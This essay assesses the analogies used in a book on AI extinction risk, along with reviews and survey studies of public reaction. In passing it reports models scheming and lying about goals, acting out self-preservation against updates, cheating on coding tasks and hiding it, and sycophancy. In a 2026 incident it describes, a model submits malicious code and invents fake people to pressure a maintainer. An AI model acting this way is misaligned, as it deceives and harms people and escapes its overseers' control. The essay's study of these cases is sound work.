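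The actress comparison is a good warning against judging an AI by how it talks. It also suggests that an AI, like an actress, has a life offstage and wants of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares are careful to say in the supplement that they don't think the AI is purely role-playing. They offer role-play only as a simple alternative to the idea that an AI is whatever it sounds like. But someone who hears only the comparison will probably picture a person hidden inside the AI.

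"Alien" can mean that AI will be more powerful than people, that its motives will be unfamiliar, or that it will come from outside human society. These don't have to go together. An octopus has unfamiliar motives but no power over us, while an invading army is powerful and has motives we understand. Russell's message is mainly about power, and Yudkowsky's actress is about motives. Nobody in this debate thinks AI comes from outside human society, but the word may give listeners that impression.

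Matthew Barnett pictures AIs as part of human society, unlike aliens arriving from outside it. He expects them to be trained on human data, fluent in human languages and familiar with human concepts. They would work with people and befriend hundreds of millions of them. People would inspect AIs and select the ones they trusted, progress would be gradual, and regulation would grow as AI became more important. Barnett called this picture deliberately evocative and said it was not an argument.

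He is clearly right about where AI comes from, and his picture corrects the impression of an invasion. But it doesn't settle what motives an AI will have, because an AI can learn human concepts without caring about what humans care about.

Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that alien motives need not be fatal, because AIs that have them might still behave reliably enough. He is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he thinks relying on such AIs would be extremely dangerous once they were smarter than people.

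### Six cases of strange behaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares say there is already evidence of alien motives. In the supplement's *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they list six cases:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4, a model from the company Anthropic, schemed, lied about its goals and tried to write self-spreading malware.
- In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, nine out of ten models showed, "or at least acted out", a willingness to kill a human to avoid an update.
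- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. One user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated again where it was harder to spot.
- Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Several chatbots fed their users' delusions, in some cases with suicide attempts following.

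They write that these cases look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that every one of them is distinctly human, since Hitler was a real person and people also flatter, cheat and blackmail. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that you don't suspect a colleague who brings in homemade cookies of plotting to poison the office merely because it's logically possible.

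They are right that the six cases are poor evidence for the word "alien". The same supplement page has better examples, such as a model that kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to protect them, and a model whose terrible prose other models praised. But human-like behaviour isn't necessarily safe, as the Hitler example shows. The cookie example also assumes part of what it should prove. You trust your colleague because you know a lot about what people who bake for the office usually want, and the dispute is about whether we can apply that knowledge to AIs.

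Yudkowsky and Soares point out that chatbots will say it is harmful to encourage a psychotic person's delusions, yet some do it anyway. They suggest that the model may temporarily lose track of what it knows, or may be pursuing something other than friendliness, but they admit that this is speculation. An incident in 2026 made it possible to study the same kind of gap between what a model says and what it does by experiment.

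### The 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave several models a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 looked for a solution outside the simulation. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs.

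Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, or specifically told it not to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear to have no legitimate solution. But it also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

Much of this looks human. People have long invented supporters, and they make excuses like the model's. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the task from a summary of the original run, using simulated responses so that nothing reached the real internet. Mythos 5 often decided that the maintainer was not a real person, for example because the project contained a file meant for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid justification they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers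 call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably aimed at finishing the task.

Other results look less like human behaviour. The researchers edited the summary to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real and not involved in the test. As they added more, Mythos 5 became more likely to say, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it kept attacking in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Human swindlers also know that their victims are real, but they usually have something to gain, whereas Mythos 5 was only finishing an exercise.

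I wouldn't call this behaviour clearly alien or clearly human, and neither word would have helped AISI know what to guard against, whereas the warning "It may do almost anything to finish the task" would have. The incident also doesn't support the other two meanings of "alien", because one careful human stopped the attack and the model was on the internet only because its testers had put it there. Barnett's picture, in which people inspect and correct AIs, fits somewhat better, since AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. But the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

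Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for Claude Opus 5.5. This looks like the gradual correction that Barnett and colleagues expect. However, the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were being tested for alignment, and the researchers couldn't tell how much this explained the improvement. Yudkowsky's actress analogy raises the same worry, that a model may behave differently when it isn't being watched, but these results don't suggest that there is a hidden person behind the behaviour.

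## How do reviewers and lay audiences respond to these analogies?

Lee, who objects to the chess comparison, and MacAskill, who objects to the evolution one, already follow the debate about AI. MIRI also wanted to reach people who don't. Book reviewers were among the first to say how the comparisons might strike that wider audience, though most of the reviewers also knew the debate well.

Grace Byron, who reviewed the book for the Washington Post, was the closest to an ordinary reader. In the extract in Book Marks' *5 Reviews You Need to Read This Week* (2025), she compares some of the parables to "gibberish" and complains that they sometimes patronise readers and sometimes go over their heads. She thought there were too many parables, whose characters include alien birds who discuss how many stones a nest should contain and Aztec warriors who don't know about guns.

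Another extract from her review, in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, shows she understood that a superintelligence might destroy people because it had other uses for their atoms. But she also thought Yudkowsky and Soares were implying that AI may already be sentient and may have learned to hide it. The actress comparison can suggest a similar hidden person, although she doesn't say which passage gave her the idea.

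The reviewer in Transformer's *Book Review* called the comparisons with evolution "elegant" and the parables "often effective", but found the style smug. One parable begins with the assurance that nothing like it ever happened, "it being just a parable". The reviewer also objected that humans are far more capable than monkeys and yet keep them around, and found no convincing explanation of why a superintelligence wouldn't do the same with us. A commenter replied that the online supplement addresses this objection using the example of horses, and that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species. The reply is good, but the reviewer had read the whole book without coming across it.

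### Two insiders disagree

Clara Collier and Buck Shlegeris both take the danger of superintelligence seriously and think the book's argument has a large gap, but they give newcomers opposite advice.

In *More Was Possible*, her 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the magazine Asterisk, Collier complains of "examples that don't quite make sense". Yudkowsky and Soares say that AIs are "grown, not crafted" to explain why AIs will have strange values that nobody can control. Collier points out that Yudkowsky had already reached that conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would craft AIs by hand. He argued then that an AI's values would change suddenly as it rapidly improved itself. According to Collier, the book gives the idea of such rapid progress only two sentences in its introduction. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on it. If she is right that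 they do, readers will remember an image that was never the main reason for the conclusion. She tells newcomers to read his old blog posts instead.

Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, called the first two parts of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "the best available explanation of the basic case" for a general audience. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he praised its treatment of evolution as clear and thoughtful, but noted that it omits many differences between evolution and AI training. He still rejects the book's thesis. He has a lot of sympathy for the claim that everyone would die if someone built a superintelligence with today's techniques, but he says the book switches between that claim and the unqualified one in its title. He argues that researchers may have spent years working with powerful AIs and seeing them misbehave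 before anyone can build a superintelligence, and that the book says almost nothing about why this experience wouldn't help.

Shlegeris would still recommend the book, because he thinks readers are better off coming to believe some wrong things than never meeting a serious argument about the danger. Collier replies, in effect, that the wrong things matter because different stories about how AI takes over call for different policies. They disagree about what an introduction is for, and would still do so even if they agreed about every analogy in the book.

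The answer also depends on what newcomers take away from the analogies. Collier wrote that she couldn't begin to guess whether they would find Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, convincing. Shlegeris said he wasn't very good at predicting how laypeople would respond, and Transformer's reviewer conceded that the style might appeal to them. The publisher quotes one enthusiastic layman, the actor Stephen Fry, who admired the pair's "brilliant gift for analogy, metaphor and parable", but publishers print only favorable endorsements.

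### The science-fiction objection

Byron also complained that the book ignores job loss, racism and damage to the environment. Many AI ethics scholars go further and argue that stories about rogue superintelligence distract from such harms.

*The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, opens at a US Senate forum in late 2023. Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone there for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, and the answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna call such estimates "based in fantasy rather than data or empirical fact". They contrast them with the arrest of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police detained in front of his two young daughters because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched his driver's license photo to footage of a thief. In an earlier Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm.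 Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they accused corporate AI labs of steering regulators towards "imaginary scenarios".

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in 2023 to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They wrote in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* that science fiction "has primed us to think of terminators and killer robots", and that such worries had "sucked up the oxygen". They accepted, though, that someone should think about AI's long-term effects. Two years later, in an essay quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they criticised both optimists and pessimists for treating AI as "akin to a separate species". They prefer to see it as a normal technology, like electricity.

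Others suspect that warnings about AI risk are self-serving. In a paper introduced by DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that people trying to build human-level AI use the language of safety to avoid answering for the harm they do. When AI executives signed a warning about extinction in 2023, an engineer at Gebru's institute called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*. The charge may or may not be true of the executives, but it fits Yudkowsky and Soares poorly, because they want to make it illegal even to publish research into more powerful AI.

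The critics claim that the imagery misdescribes AI and that it distracts people. Their own comparisons don't describe AI especially well. Bender and Hanna wrote that language models can't reason, and likened them to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toy that answers any question with a stock phrase. AI systems have since become good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad. The comparison to electricity is better for showing that a technology can take decades to spread through an economy than for showing what AI might do unasked. Electricity does nothing comparable to what Mythos 5 did when it invented fake people to get its code approved.

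Researchers can test the second claim. In survey experiments published in the journal PNAS in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which already concerned them more.

This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that members of the public have a limited amount of worry to divide among risks. We can infer less from it about legislators, whose time really is limited. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, a review of the literature on existential risk from AI, complain about the effect on regulation rather than on public opinion, as do Bender and Hanna in their description of the Senate forum. A survey of headline readers can't show what Schumer would have asked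 about instead.

### Does it matter if people say that AI "thinks"?

Bender objects even to the term "artificial intelligence". She said on a podcast covered by GeekWire that it is "inherently anthropomorphizing" (it makes a machine sound human) and oversells the technology. If she is right, comparing an AI to an actress should be much worse.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in humanlike terms changes what people believe about it. They recruited 900 Americans online and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Most read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, written in humanlike or plainer terms. Where the humanlike version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", the plainer one said "the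 mechanisms behind them".

The researchers compared answers before and after the reading on 13 measures. On 12 of them, the evidence favoured no difference between the two wordings, and on the thirteenth it was inconclusive. The humanlike version didn't lead readers to blame developers less for the harm their systems caused, which is one of the effects critics of such language fear.

A fifth group of 97 people read about the dangers of AI, and their views did change. Their rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. The researchers found the result on losing control of AI inconclusive. But the statements people rated after reading were more extreme than those they rated before, so agreement fell in every group. It fell by only 0.14 points among people who read about danger, compared with 0.29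 to 0.75 in the other groups. The danger texts may therefore have made people more worried about losing control, though the researchers didn't report testing this difference.

The result on wording is only limited reassurance for defenders of the book's comparisons. Writing that a model "thinks" is a small change to an article about something else, whereas readers of a parable about aliens spend several pages imagining a mind. Participants may also have formed their picture of AI long before the experiment, and a single reading session can't measure the effect of hearing the same language for years.

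### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is the study closest to the book. Soares spoke about the book at Harvard for about 13 minutes in March 2026. Greg Kestin, a physicist there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of the roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed surveys before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded.

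The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change. People chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers counted each range as its midpoint, so the median couldn't rise by less than 20 points. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. How people's answers changed depended on how much they had already heard about the subject.

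| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing at all. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments. A simpler explanation is that the experts had already heard the arguments. There were only ten experts, two of whom changed their views, so there is little to explain.

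The study had no control group, so it can't show how much people's views would have changed after a different talk, or just from answering the same question twice. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", and may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous survey. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. The paper acknowledges the unusual audience and the social pressure. It is reasonable to conclude that an hour like this can change the views of interested newcomers, at least while they are still at the event. But they heard a talk, an interview and other people's questions, so the results can't show whether any analogy made a difference.

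### What happens when people see the other side?

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a rougher poll from 2024 that did vary whether people saw counterarguments, which is relevant to honesty. The pollsters asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed them an argument that AI is dangerous, and asked again. In the first round, they listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. In the main round of 500 people, they left the counterarguments out, and 20% raised their estimates while 15% lowered them.

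A speaker who states the relevant differences along with an analogy may persuade fewer people than one who doesn't, which is a problem for anyone who wants speakers to state them. The Harvard audience heard counterarguments too and still moved up on average, perhaps because Soares was there to answer them. One reader of the AI Impacts poll similarly suggested printing a reply under each counterargument.

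The pollsters called their work "small and scrappy", and some of the results support that description. As a control, they included an argument that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It was the third worst at raising people's estimates of the probability of catastrophe, but people rated it the third most compelling. One participant gave an argument four out of five for being compelling, then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

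The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control. Arguments about dangerous new agents, including one that presented AI as a second species, raised them less. This is weak evidence that the alien comparison isn't the most persuasive one available, and the music result is a good reason not to rely on that evidence.

### Which message would make people act?

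MIRI wants governments to act, so a message that convinces people but doesn't move them to do anything isn't enough. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

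Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. Even among 18-to-24-year-olds, existential risk came fourth of the six themes. The researchers, who work for campaign and policy groups, suggest that people avoid thinking about death and have nothing in their own lives to compare with an AI takeover. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI.

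That second explanation could be a reason to use analogies, since a good one connects an unfamiliar danger to something familiar. The test can't confirm this, because it wasn't designed to compare analogies with plain statements. It also made people rank the themes, so a message about extinction could finish last and still move some people to act. Three short messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about extinction, and nobody checked whether the respondents later signed or wrote anything.

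Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 poll in which 70% of US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People can agree with that and still be more willing to write to Congress about their children, so the ranking isn't evidence that they reject the idea of extinction risk, either.

### Persuasion and understanding

None of these studies compares an analogy with a literal argument for the same claim. Hou and colleagues changed verbs and descriptions, and their danger texts were mostly expert warnings and accounts of experiments. The Harvard event did not separate its different elements. AI Impacts compared different arguments, and Trippenbach and colleagues compared different subjects.

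The studies also measured people's opinions, not whether they had understood the case for the danger. Kestin and Soares asked how confident people were in their estimates. Newcomers' confidence rose most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, which Kestin and Soares think fits a sense of greater clarity. But someone with a vivid and mistaken picture of AI will feel clearer too. AI Impacts asked people whether they understood the argument, but people who have misunderstood tend to say yes. Hou and colleagues did test comprehension properly, but they used the test to exclude careless readers, and many of its questions were about details such as what happened to a Microsoft chatbot in 2016.

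A better experiment would randomly assign newcomers to hear the sucralose story, the story of the ChatGPT update that made the chatbot flatter people, or a plain statement that training can produce something other than what the trainers wanted. Everyone would then estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and answer questions about the argument, such as whether an AI would have to hate people to harm them, and whether one example shows that something usually happens. If the people who heard about sucralose gave higher estimates than the others but did no better on the questions, the story would have persuaded them without helping them understand.
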